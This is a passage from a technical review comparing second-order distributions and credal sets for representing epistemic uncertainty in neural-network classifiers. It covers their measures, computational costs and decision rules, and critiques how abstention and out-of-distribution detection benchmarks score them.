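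Under the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, epistemic uncertainty is the members' average top probability minus the top probability of their average prediction. In the blurred photograph, all three networks favour cat. Their top probabilities average 0.6 and their average prediction also gives cat 0.6, so the score is 0. Knowing which network was right would not change the chosen class, and so would not reduce the expected loss. WD is 0.4 for the same photograph because it measures disagreement about the probabilities even when that disagreement does not affect the chosen class. Its companion measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty are nevertheless the same as those for the zero-one loss.

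A credal set has no weights, so expected savings are undefined. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a framework for measuring both kinds of uncertainty in credal sets and place it in the literature on proper scoring rules. Hdiff is the range of the lowest achievable logarithmic losses across the set, and any other proper loss could replace the logarithmic loss. Squared error, summed over both classes, would give 0.18 for [0, 0.1], 0.005 for [0.45, 0.55], and 0.5 for both [0, 0.5] and [0, 1]. The defects of Hdiff therefore come from subtracting one entropy from another, not from the logarithm alone.

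The other construction takes the largest additional loss a forecaster could incur by predicting one distribution in the set when another is right. With squared error and two classes this is 2(b − a)², which ranks intervals the same way GH and MMI do. With logarithmic loss it is infinite for any interval of nonzero width that has 0 or 1 as an endpoint. The same loss can therefore yield a well-behaved measure for distributions and an unusable one for credal sets, so using it for both doesn't by itself make the comparison fair.

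### What each measure costs to compute

Computing MI and LWV takes one pass through the M × K predicted probabilities, while computing WD requires solving a convex optimisation problem over K numbers, where any local optimum is also global.

Computing Hdiff requires finding the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set, and the lowest is harder to find. For an interval credal set, one can find the highest entropy by giving every class the same probability, moving it to the nearest bound for any class whose interval excludes it, and adjusting the shared value until the probabilities sum to one. The lowest entropy always lies at a corner of the set, and the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of classes.

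GH takes the most computation because its sum runs over all 2^K sets of classes. Ten classes have 1,024 such sets, and applying the mass formula directly takes 59,049 terms, since each set requires a sum over its own subsets. That is manageable, but a hundred classes have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets, and computing GH is far from feasible for ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes. Wang and colleagues therefore call GH impractical for large numbers of classes.

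The definition of MMI also refers to all sets of classes, but Chau and colleagues provide an upper bound whose cost grows only linearly with K. A bound of this kind is easy to derive for an interval credal set. The gap between the upper and lower probability of any event can exceed neither the sum of all upper bounds minus 1 nor 1 minus the sum of all lower bounds, so

MMI ≤ min( Σ_k U_k − 1 , 1 − Σ_k L_k )

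For the photograph, the two expressions give 0.4 and 0.3, and the smaller one equals the exact MMI. With two classes the bound is always exact.

The MMI is hard to compute exactly only for the interval credal set. For the hull, it is the largest total variation distance between any two of the M predictions, so five networks require only ten comparisons, each over K classes.

Chau and colleagues tested MMI and their linear-time bound on selective classification. They report strong performance against established measures, and better performance when there are too many classes for the older measures to handle. Part of that advantage is feasibility, since exact GH cannot be computed with that many classes. A study with ten classes can include all six measures, but one with a thousand has to leave out exact GH, so its conclusions about credal sets will depend on the remaining measures.

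## Theoretical arguments for distributions and for credal sets

A user has to decide whether to weight the candidate predictions before computing any of these scores. The dispute over weights is older than neural networks, and it starts with the case of someone who knows nothing about the true class probabilities.

### Whether equal weights can express ignorance

A Bayesian who knows nothing about a coin will usually treat every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Advocates of credal sets object that this is already a claim about the coin. Peter Walley and Isaac Levi built theories of inference and decision on sets of probabilities instead, and Dubois, Prade and Smets argued in 1996 that sets express ignorance better. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in machine learning, saying that a distribution always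 requires assumptions beyond which models are plausible and which are not.

In the coin's case, even weights over the chance of heads on one toss imply a probability of 1/3 for two heads in two tosses. A user without evidence has no grounds for that number, whereas the credal set of all possible chances allows any probability from 0 to 1. Results from even weights also depend on which quantity is weighted evenly. The probability that the chance of two heads is below 1/4 is 1/2 if the weights are even over the chance of heads on one toss, but 1/4 if they are even over the chance of two heads.

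The assumption becomes stronger with more classes. Under a uniform second-order distribution over ten classes, the chance that any class has a probability above one half is only about 2 per cent. This is a strange prior for photographs, because one label is usually almost certain.

An argument in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) supports the Bayesian side. A uniform distribution over heads and tails could mean either that the coin is fair or that its bias is unknown. A uniform second-order distribution, over the possible chances of heads, can only describe the learner's knowledge, because the coin has just one true chance of heads.

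The choice of prior also matters less as evidence accumulates. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a uniform prior leaves about 95 per cent of the probability on chances of heads between 0.57 and 0.63, and so does almost any other smooth prior. A set of priors can fail to narrow in this way. Suppose the set represents complete ignorance by including, for every possible chance of heads, a prior that puts all its probability on that chance. Updating cannot change a prior that puts all its probability on 0.9, so after the thousand tosses the set still contains every chance strictly between 0 and 1. A credal set that narrows with evidence has to exclude some priors, which is an assumption, just as choosing a single prior is.

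The argument from ignorance is somewhat weaker for M neural networks, because weighting the networks equally means weighting each prediction by how often sampling or training produced it. That frequency is evidence to the extent that the sampling follows a posterior.

### From beliefs to decisions

A single distribution ranks all available actions by expected utility. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) defines a ranking for credal sets, in which one action is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs of actions unranked. For the blurred photograph in the earlier sections, the probability of cat ranged from 0.5 to 0.7 and averaged 0.6. Suppose a ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the animal is a cat. Someone who uses the average buys it. Under the credal set, neither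 buying nor declining dominates, because buying is better under some distributions and worse under others.

Levi accepted this result. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) follows him in treating the members of a credal set as permissible models for evaluating decisions, without commitment to any one of them. Preparing for the worst case would instead mean acting on the least favourable member.

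Someone who must act on a credal set needs a further rule, and Singh and colleagues discuss averaging the expected utilities or taking the lowest. A Bayesian can object to both. Singh and colleagues show that averaging with fixed weights leads to the same actions as believing a single distribution from the set, so the user still has to supply weights. A user who follows the worst-case rule can turn down a sure gain. Suppose a second ticket costs 0.42 and pays 1 if the animal is not a cat. The worst-case user refuses the first ticket because the probability of "cat" might be only 0.5, and refuses the second because the probability of "not cat" might be only 0.3, even though the two tickets together cost 0.97 and always pay 1. A user with any single probability for "cat" would buy at least one of them.

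Proponents of credal sets can answer that the person who bears the consequences should choose the decision rule. A hospital and an advertiser could take the same credal set from one model and apply different degrees of caution to it. This is an advantage when the model's developer doesn't know its users, but the users must still choose weights or a worst-case rule.

### What the intervals leave out

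Singh and colleagues also prove that two sets of distributions give the same range of expected utilities in every decision problem if and only if they have the same convex hull. Replacing M predictions with their hull therefore doesn't affect the decisions of a user whose rule depends only on that range. Replacing them with the interval credal set can change the decision, as an example with three new predictions shows.

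| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Network E | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Network F | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Interval | [0.35, 0.70] | [0.20, 0.45] | [0.05, 0.32] |

All three networks rank cat first, and so does every weighted average of them. But the interval set also contains (0.35, 0.45, 0.20), which ranks dog first. This disagreement comes entirely from the interval construction, which combines F's low probability for cat with E's high probability for dog. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead consider the hull, which avoids this problem and is easy to use because the lowest and highest probabilities of any event each occur at one of the M predictions.

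The hull and the intervals both tend to widen as the ensemble grows, so in practice the ensemble's size implicitly controls how cautious they are. Suppose that M predictions for one class are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The expected distance between the lowest and the highest is (M − 1)/(M + 1), which is 0.67 for five draws, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. The variance across the draws is also too low for small M, by a factor of (M − 1)/M, but it settles at a value that depends on where most of the probability lies. The range, however, keeps growing towards the most extreme predictions possible. A Gaussian over a network's weights rules out no setting of them, so given enough draws the intervals could become almost uninformative even if nearly all the draws agreed.

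One remedy is to admit only plausible models. Löhr and colleagues keep those whose likelihood on the training data is at least a chosen fraction α of the best-fitting model's. Additional members can then fill in the set but not extend it past a fixed boundary, and a single badly fitting network can no longer widen it. The choice of α is still a judgement. After six heads in ten tosses, α = 0.9 admits chances of heads between about 0.53 and 0.67, and α = 0.8 admits about 0.49 to 0.70, so only the second set includes a fair coin. Löhr and colleagues also note that ordinary ensemble members tend to cluster near the best-fitting model, so a set built from them can be too narrow even though its size has no upper limit in principle.

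### Abstaining when no class dominates

Credal sets have their own abstention rule. One class dominates another if its lower probability exceeds the other's upper probability, and the model returns every class that no other class dominates. In the blurred photograph, the interval for cat was [0.5, 0.7], for dog [0.1, 0.4] and for fox [0.1, 0.3], so cat dominates both and the model returns it alone. For networks D, E and F, cat's lower probability of 0.35 is above fox's upper probability of 0.32 but below dog's of 0.45, so cat dominates only fox. The model returns "cat or dog", or abstains if the user needs a single answer. The pair can still be useful, for instance to an expert who then only has to tell the two apart.

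For an interval credal set built from M predictions, comparing the bounds gives the same result as checking whether every distribution in the set favours the first class, because the set always contains a distribution that combines the first class's lowest probability with the second's highest. For the hull, checking every distribution is less strict than comparing the bounds, and would return cat alone for networks D, E and F.

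Dominance, rejecting inputs whose score is above a threshold, and minimising expected loss are three different decision rules. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a referral to an expert has a loss of c. To minimise expected loss, a user of the second-order distribution refers the input if one minus the highest average probability is greater than c. The table shows the results of the three rules in two-class cases, with a threshold of 0.2 on the width of the interval and c = 0.3.

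| Probabilities of the first class | Average | Width threshold | Dominance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks at 0.51 | 0.51 | Predicts | Predicts | Refers |
| Evenly spread over [0.45, 0.55] | 0.50 | Predicts | Returns both | Refers |
| Evenly spread over [0.6, 1] | 0.80 | Refers | Predicts | Predicts |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.4 | 0.80 | Refers | Returns both | Predicts |

The width threshold doesn't take into account where the interval lies, so it accepts a near tie and rejects a case in which every network predicts the same class. Dominance handles both cases sensibly but doesn't account for randomness in the outcome, and in the first row it makes a prediction that will be wrong 49 per cent of the time. It also has no adjustable threshold. A given credal set either determines the prediction or doesn't, so a user who wants to refer exactly a tenth of the inputs also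 needs a score.

The expected-cost rule depends only on the average prediction, so epistemic uncertainty has no separate role in the decision to abstain if the user trusts that average and wants only to avoid errors. It matters if the user doubts the average or can obtain information that would resolve the disagreement among the predictions. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect a purely epistemic score to be the best guide to abstention in either representation.

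Decisions based on a credal set can take losses into account if referral is one of the actions. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and referral has a loss of c. Predicting cat dominates referral if the lower probability of cat exceeds 1 − c, and referral dominates if the upper probability of every class is below 1 − c. For the blurred photograph, referral dominates when c is 0.2, and predicting cat dominates referral when c is 0.6. When c is 0.4, neither action dominates the other, and a user who minimises worst-case expected loss refers.

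### Why ordinary labels cannot teach a second-order distribution

In evidential deep learning, a single network outputs a Dirichlet distribution for each input and is trained by minimising a loss on ordinary labelled examples. Bengs et al. (2022) show that the usual losses don't favour outputs whose spread matches the learner's epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary training can recover the class probabilities because labels are random draws from them, but it has no comparable draws for learning a second-order distribution. Such draws can't exist, because each input has only one true vector of class probabilities.

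The simplest loss averages the ordinary loss of each candidate prediction over the second-order distribution Q. Suppose the label is cat and Q gives equal weight to cat probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The average logarithmic loss is 0.367, but it falls to 0.357 if Q puts all its weight on 0.7. Because the ordinary loss is convex, moving all of Q's weight to its mean never increases the average loss. The optimal Q is therefore concentrated at a single point, regardless of the size of the training set.

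To prevent this collapse, many designers add a penalty to the loss of each example, equal to λ times the KL divergence of Q from the uniform distribution. A coin shows the effect. If f is the share of heads, the optimum under logarithmic loss is the Beta distribution, the two-class case of the Dirichlet, with parameters

1 + f/λ and 1 + (1 − f)/λ

A Bayesian with a uniform prior would obtain 1 + fN and 1 + (1 − f)N after N tosses. The penalised loss thus replaces N with 1/λ, so with λ = 0.01 the spread is that of a hundred tosses, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or a million. Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that Q never converges to the truth if λ is too large, and collapses to a point again if λ is too small, though in the coin example it only becomes extremely narrow. Setting λ = 1/N would fix the coin example. But an image classifier has no single N, since it may have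 seen thousands of cats and three foxes, and Bengs and colleagues object that a schedule for λ would again control the uncertainty from outside.

Their simulations show that λ sets the level of uncertainty arbitrarily, but not that the uncertainty stops falling as data accumulate. For a fair coin and λ = 10, the entropy of Q falls from 9.96 bits after ten tosses to 4.87 after 100,000. An entropy of 0 means that Q is a single point, and 9.97 means that it is uniform. Each of the last two tenfold increases in data lowers the entropy by 1.66 bits, the rate at which an ordinary posterior narrows. This pattern is consistent with applying the penalty once to the whole data set rather than once per example.

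Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any other loss could succeed. Under such a loss, a learner with belief Q would minimize its expected loss by reporting Q. No loss can meet the strict version of this requirement, in which reporting Q must have a lower expected loss than any other report, because the learner's expected loss on a label depends on Q only through its average. For example, a learner certain that a coin is fair and one with no idea of its bias both expect heads with probability 1/2. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for both learners, so their two different beliefs cannot each be the unique best report.

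They go further in their theorem, which states that Q cannot even tie for the best under certain conditions. This is too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the average prediction meets the first of their conditions, but Q always ties for the best under this score because the score ignores spread. The weaker result is enough for their conclusion that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior.

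### Which methods the results affect

The results apply to networks that learn second-order distributions by minimising a loss on labels. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, list sixteen such methods for classification, regression and counts. They propose comparing these methods with a reference distribution, the predictions that ordinary networks would give if trained on many fresh data sets of the same size. In a two-class simulation, they approximated this reference with 100 resampled training sets. One common loss produced almost no spread without a penalty, and adding a penalty increased the spread but still left it clearly different from the reference, most of all where there were no training data. They describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" that λ fixes for the training set as a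 whole.

Evidential networks can still do well at OOD detection, which only requires scoring unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores may in effect estimate how densely the training data cover a region. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, also interpret the methods as OOD detectors and conclude that they succeed despite poor uncertainty estimates. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a second-order distribution is faithful.

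These results do not cover deep ensembles or posterior sampling, because each of their networks learns ordinary class probabilities from an ordinary loss. Variational inference does include a KL penalty, but it applies once to the distribution over weights, so its influence fades as data accumulate. An ensemble's spread is still not guaranteed to be right, since it depends on the seeds and the training procedure. The argument about averages also applies to test labels, so with one label per input, no loss can reward an ensemble specifically for having the right spread.

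### Whether learned credal sets escape the limit

A network that learns to output credal sets from ordinary labels faces a similar obstacle. If the loss is computed on the worst member of the set, a single distribution is optimal, because any member alone does at least as well as the whole set. If the loss is computed on the best member, the set of all distributions is optimal, because it always contains one that gives the correct label a probability of 1. Mixing the two losses requires a weight that, like λ, has to come from outside.

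Singh and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic score can strictly reward truthful reports of credal sets, and that any score that does not penalise them must be constant. Under a score that does not penalise truthful reports, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 must have at least as high an expected score from reporting that interval as from reporting 0.7, for every chance in the interval. But a forecaster who is certain that the chance is 0.7 must do at least as well by reporting 0.7 as by reporting the interval. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score when the chance is 0.7. Applying the same argument to the interval from 0 to 1 shows that all reports must earn the same score.

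They get around the theorem by having the user draw the averaging weights at random after the forecaster reports, then give the forecaster a share of the resulting utility. This restores a strict incentive, provided that every precise forecast has a unique best action. They leave its use in machine learning to future work.

Credal sets computed from M ordinary networks avoid the limit in the same way as ensembles, and they are also uncertified. Richer labels help both representations. The label distributions that Javanmardi and colleagues need for their coverage guarantee also let them fit a Dirichlet distribution under which the observed probability vectors are likely, and they can then build the credal set from that distribution. In practice the vectors are noisy because the number of annotators is limited.

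## How abstention and out-of-distribution detection are scored

Data sets have no labels for how much a network does not know, so researchers judge an uncertainty score by how well it works for abstention and OOD detection. In each test, they rank inputs by the score and summarize the ranking with a single metric. The choice of metric, test images and classifier can change which uncertainty measure performs best, even if the representation stays the same.

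### The accuracy–rejection curve and its ceiling

The accuracy–rejection curve plots, for every rejection rate, a model's accuracy on the predictions that remain after the user rejects the most uncertain ones. Suppose a model classifies ten photographs and gets two wrong, and the user rejects the two with the highest uncertainty scores. Accuracy on the remaining eight is 1.0 if both errors were rejected, 0.875 if one was, and 0.75 if neither was. The area under the curve, AUARC, is its average height. Random rejection leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so its expected AUARC equals the model's accuracy without rejection.

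A perfect score does not reach an AUARC of 1, because some errors remain whenever the user rejects too few cases. Let a be the accuracy without rejection and c the share of cases the user keeps. A perfect score removes every error before any correct case, so the accuracy is a/c until c falls to a, and 1 from there on. The area is

a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a(1 − ln a)

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, derive the same limit for the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the retained cases against the share retained. The area under that curve, AURC, is 1 minus AUARC, so lower is better.

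| Accuracy | AUARC, random rejection | AUARC, perfect rejection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.9785 | 0.1785 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9948 | 0.0948 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9987 | 0.0487 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.0099 |

For a model with 95 per cent accuracy, everything from random to perfect rejection fits between 0.95 and 0.9987. A difference of 0.001 between two measures looks negligible but is 2 per cent of that range. (The formula assumes a large test set. For the ten photographs, the best possible average is 0.969, not 0.979.)

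The table also shows that a more accurate model can have a higher AUARC despite ranking its predictions less well. A model with 90 per cent accuracy whose score covers three quarters of the distance to the ceiling has an AUARC of 0.971, while one with 95 per cent accuracy whose score covers only half the distance has 0.974. Geifman and colleagues subtract the best possible AURC from the observed one to try to remove the effect of accuracy. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which the difference still depended on accuracy. Even for random rejection, whose ranking contains no information, the difference at accuracy a is −a ln a, which falls from 0.095 at 90 per cent accuracy to 0.049 at 95 per cent.

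### How much one confident error costs

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended AURC as the main score for methods that try to catch a classifier's errors. Many researchers had used the failure AUROC, the probability that a random error gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct prediction. This score ignores accuracy, so a method that alters the classifier can improve its failure AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability of the correct class, beat Monte Carlo dropout on failure AUROC. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both collections.

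Two years later Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert joined Traub in arguing against AURC. Their main objection is to how it weights individual errors. The case the model is most certain about stays in the retained set at every rejection rate. If the model gets that case wrong, the error lowers the accuracy each time, and by more as the retained set shrinks.

| Position of the error, from the most certain | Loss in AUARC | Increase in AUGRC |
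|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

In a large test set, each error adds to the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in proportion to ln(1/q), where q is the share of cases ranked at least as certain as the misclassified one. An error at the edge of the most certain 1 per cent adds 6.6 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. This difference follows from the definition of AURC, not from noisy estimation. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) rewrite AURC as a reweighted average loss and prove that estimates from finite test sets converge to it.

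The last column of the table gives the alternative from Traub and colleagues, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk is the share of all cases, including the rejected ones, that the model both accepts and gets wrong. If the user rejects two of the ten photographs and one error remains, the ordinary risk is 1/8 and the generalized risk is 1/10. For a large test set,

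AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This is the chance that, of two randomly drawn cases, the first is an error and ranks as more certain than the second. It improves whenever accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

AUARC can be higher for a model that is less accurate and worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions. Suppose two models each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. Model A is wrong at positions 1 and 10, and model B at positions 4, 5 and 6. A has the higher accuracy (0.8 against 0.7) and the higher failure AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), but B has the higher AUARC (0.741 against 0.697). AUGRC, for which lower is better, ranks A first (0.11 against 0.18).

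Traub and colleagues report a case on CIFAR-10 in which a dropout-based score had a better AURC than a score with both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking. A few of the 446 errors caused this, all made with high confidence on ambiguous or mislabelled images. In the paper's comparison of thirteen scores on six data sets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

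AUARC averages accuracy evenly over all rejection rates, so rejecting 90 to 100 per cent of the inputs counts as much as rejecting 0 to 10 per cent. Most users would never reject that many inputs, but those who accept only the safest few per cent have reason to care most about confident errors. If two uncertainty measures use the same predictions, accuracy is constant and AUGRC ranks them exactly as the failure AUROC does. A lead in AUARC but not in AUGRC then suggests that a few confident errors or mislabelled photographs decided the result.

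### Rejecting by total or by epistemic uncertainty

Wang and colleagues reject the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues reject those with the highest total uncertainty, as in other recent work, and use epistemic uncertainty only for OOD detection.

As the previous section showed, a purely epistemic score can keep an input for which all networks predict the same near tie between classes, and reject one for which they all predict the same class but with different probabilities. If the average predicted probabilities are accurate, the near tie is misclassified more often, so rejecting the other input first lowers AUARC. Scoring by the entropy of the average prediction rejects the near tie first.

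An epistemic measure can therefore gain AUARC by responding to aleatoric uncertainty, which is the opposite of what its designers intended. It can also lose AUARC because of its formula. Errors are more common where probabilities are near one half, but MI and Hdiff, unlike WD, GH and MMI, are most sensitive to disagreement near 0 and 1. We should expect MI and Hdiff to do worse on abstention for this reason alone, so their lower scores would be little evidence about whether distributions or credal sets describe ignorance better.

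Jaeger and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of uncertainty behave as their names suggest. They took 50 dropout passes per input and compared MI with the average entropy of the passes, the usual aleatoric measure. If the names are apt, average entropy should do better on familiar test data and MI on new classes. Average entropy was generally better on familiar data, but MI still did worse under distribution shift. For example, when images of house numbers were added to the CIFAR-10 test set, a convolutional network's AURC was 0.429 with average entropy and 0.453 with MI. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are empirically indistinguishable. However, their evidence comes from dropout, whose passes all share one trained network. The result might differ for separately trained networks that disagree more.

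*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) addresses the same problem, but Wang and colleagues point out that it leaves out credal sets. Its subtitle, *Specialized Uncertainties for Specialized Tasks*, fits the practice of choosing one score for abstention and another for OOD detection. A study that rejects inputs by epistemic uncertainty to compare representations should at least add a total-uncertainty score from the same networks, so that readers can see whether any of the epistemic measures would be worth using for abstention.

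### What AUROC measures and hides

To compute AUROC, researchers pair each OOD input with each familiar one and take the fraction of pairs in which the OOD input scores higher, counting ties as half. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.7, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5.

A detector needs a threshold in use, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently once their thresholds are set. Suppose the first scores 80 per cent of OOD inputs above every familiar input and the other 20 per cent below every familiar input. The second scores 60 per cent of familiar inputs below all other inputs, and the scores of the remaining 40 per cent have the same distribution as those of the OOD inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. At thresholds that flag 5 per cent of familiar inputs,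 the first detects 80 per cent of OOD inputs and the second detects 12.5 per cent.

Many studies also report FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR@95 above 60 per cent for scores based on the outputs of fourteen ImageNet classifiers.

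AUROC also does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the better of the two detectors above flags 80 of them and raises 495 false alarms. Jaeger and colleagues say that research often neglects the choice of threshold. A later section discusses this choice for applied systems.

### Which inputs count as out of distribution

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the types of test input with a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat is near OOD because it belongs to neither class but is related to the task. A house number is far OOD because it has nothing to do with the task. A blurred ape, or an ape of a breed missing from the training data, is an example of covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label does not, so the classifier still has a correct answer to give.

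Comparisons in this field differ in what they count as OOD. Hofman and colleagues train on ImageNet and treat the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO as near OOD, and iNaturalist and Textures as far OOD. Wang and colleagues pair CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, with very different images of house numbers and clothing. They also train a ship classifier and count corrupted photographs of the same ships as OOD. This scoring credits a detector for flagging a foggy ship even if the classifier identifies it correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) observes that the OOD evaluation depends only on the task and the training data, not on the monitored network.

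Jaeger and colleagues object that users want to catch wrong predictions rather than unusual images. When they scored methods by the errors they caught, detectors designed for OOD data did best on far OOD inputs but lost most of their lead on near ones. Simple softmax scores did better on covariate shifts. An advantage on images of house numbers is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on the shifts that usually occur in deployment.

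Some images in OOD test sets are also mislabelled as OOD, because they contain objects from the classes the network was trained on. An image of the sky, for instance, may contain an aeroplane. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets commonly used with ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet's thousand classes in 59.5 per cent of the images from Places, 41.6 per cent from SSB-hard and 25.6 per cent from Textures, but in only 2.5 per cent from the iNaturalist plants.

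If contaminated images score like ordinary familiar ones, a detector ranks them correctly in only half of their comparisons with familiar images. When they make up a share s of the out-of-distribution test set, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − s/2, which is 0.79 for SSB-hard and 0.70 for Places. A detector close to these limits can therefore look mediocre, and contamination also shrinks the gaps between detectors.

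Contamination also lowers the scores of some detectors more than others. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a large vision transformer is penalised for being correctly confident that there is a pole beside an empty desert road, while a weaker network scores better because it misses the pole. When they removed the contaminated images from the Species set, the false-positive rate fell by 33.2 per cent for a detector based on distances between features and by 25.6 per cent for the softmax baseline. Their replacement, NINCO, contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image by eye.

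A related mistake is to label a class the model was trained on as OOD, which can reverse a result. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents this way, and 0.911 after removing the class from training. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but the figures are plausible, and an AUROC well below 0.5 is a good reason to check the test set before concluding that the measure failed.

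### Whether OOD detection tests epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues make the more radical criticism that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known classes an input belongs to, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input or confident about an unfamiliar one. For example, some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label. Scores based on the network's outputs separated these uncertain but familiar photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

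A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog to classify its training data. In one such network, the internal features of cats and dogs overlapped so much that a distance-based detector scored only 0.537 on dogs. An ensemble may not solve this, because its members all learn from the same three classes and may all classify dogs as cats with high confidence.

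One of their examples is less convincing. They report that no output-based score did better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the apparent failures may be the network correctly recognizing zebras.

They argue that as familiar data accumulate, the posterior contracts around one setting of the parameters and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though OOD inputs can still occur. They illustrate this with a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a three-class classifier, whose OOD detection worsened as the training set grew. The example favours their case because the earlier layers were fixed, and a single linear layer has little freedom left once the data are plentiful. In a full network, many parameter settings can agree on all familiar inputs and still disagree elsewhere,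 and more familiar data would not remove that disagreement. Whether an ensemble finds such settings depends on its training.

The criticism applies equally to distributions and credal sets if both come from the same M predictions. AUROC cannot show that either representation describes the networks' epistemic uncertainty correctly, but it can show which measure makes better use of the disagreement among the predictions. Wang and colleagues use it for that purpose and acknowledge the criticism.

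### Scoring the credal set itself

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, share these doubts about downstream tasks and propose a more direct check. Among the inputs for which a calibrated classifier predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three classes occur 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. Their test asks whether some weighted average of the ensemble's predictions is calibrated, and it lets the weights vary from input to input because different members may be reliable in different regions. If no weighting gives calibrated predictions, the hull cannot contain the true class probabilities for every input. Passing the test does not show that the hull contains them, since a calibrated prediction can still differ from the true probabilities of individual inputs.

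A test of this kind also does not penalize large sets, so the set of all distributions always passes. A complete evaluation therefore has to measure precision too. According to Wang and colleagues, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, convert the predictions of Bayesian networks and deep ensembles into credal sets and select models by the trade-off between accuracy and precision. The conversion allows very different models to be compared on the same scale.

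The difficulty is deciding how to weigh the two qualities against each other. A hypothetical score could add two penalties. The first is the total variation distance from the correct label to the nearest distribution in the set, and the second is the set's MMI multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose the animal in the blurred photograph from the earlier sections is a cat. The interval for cat was [0.5, 0.7], the average was 0.6 and MMI was 0.3.

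| Prediction | Distance | MMI | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three networks | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Interval credal set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| All distributions | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Lower scores are better, and changing the weight λ reverses the whole order. Total ignorance scores best with the smaller weight, and the single average scores best with the larger one. A ranking of models by any such trade-off means little unless the weight is reported, preferably with results for several weights.

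### Conditions for a like-for-like comparison

To attribute a difference in scores to the representations, a comparison must first use the same predictions for both. If one team trains a credal network with 94 per cent accuracy and another trains an ensemble with 95 per cent, their AUARCs under random rejection differ by 0.01, a fifth of the range available to the better model. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing both representations from the outputs of one trained predictor.

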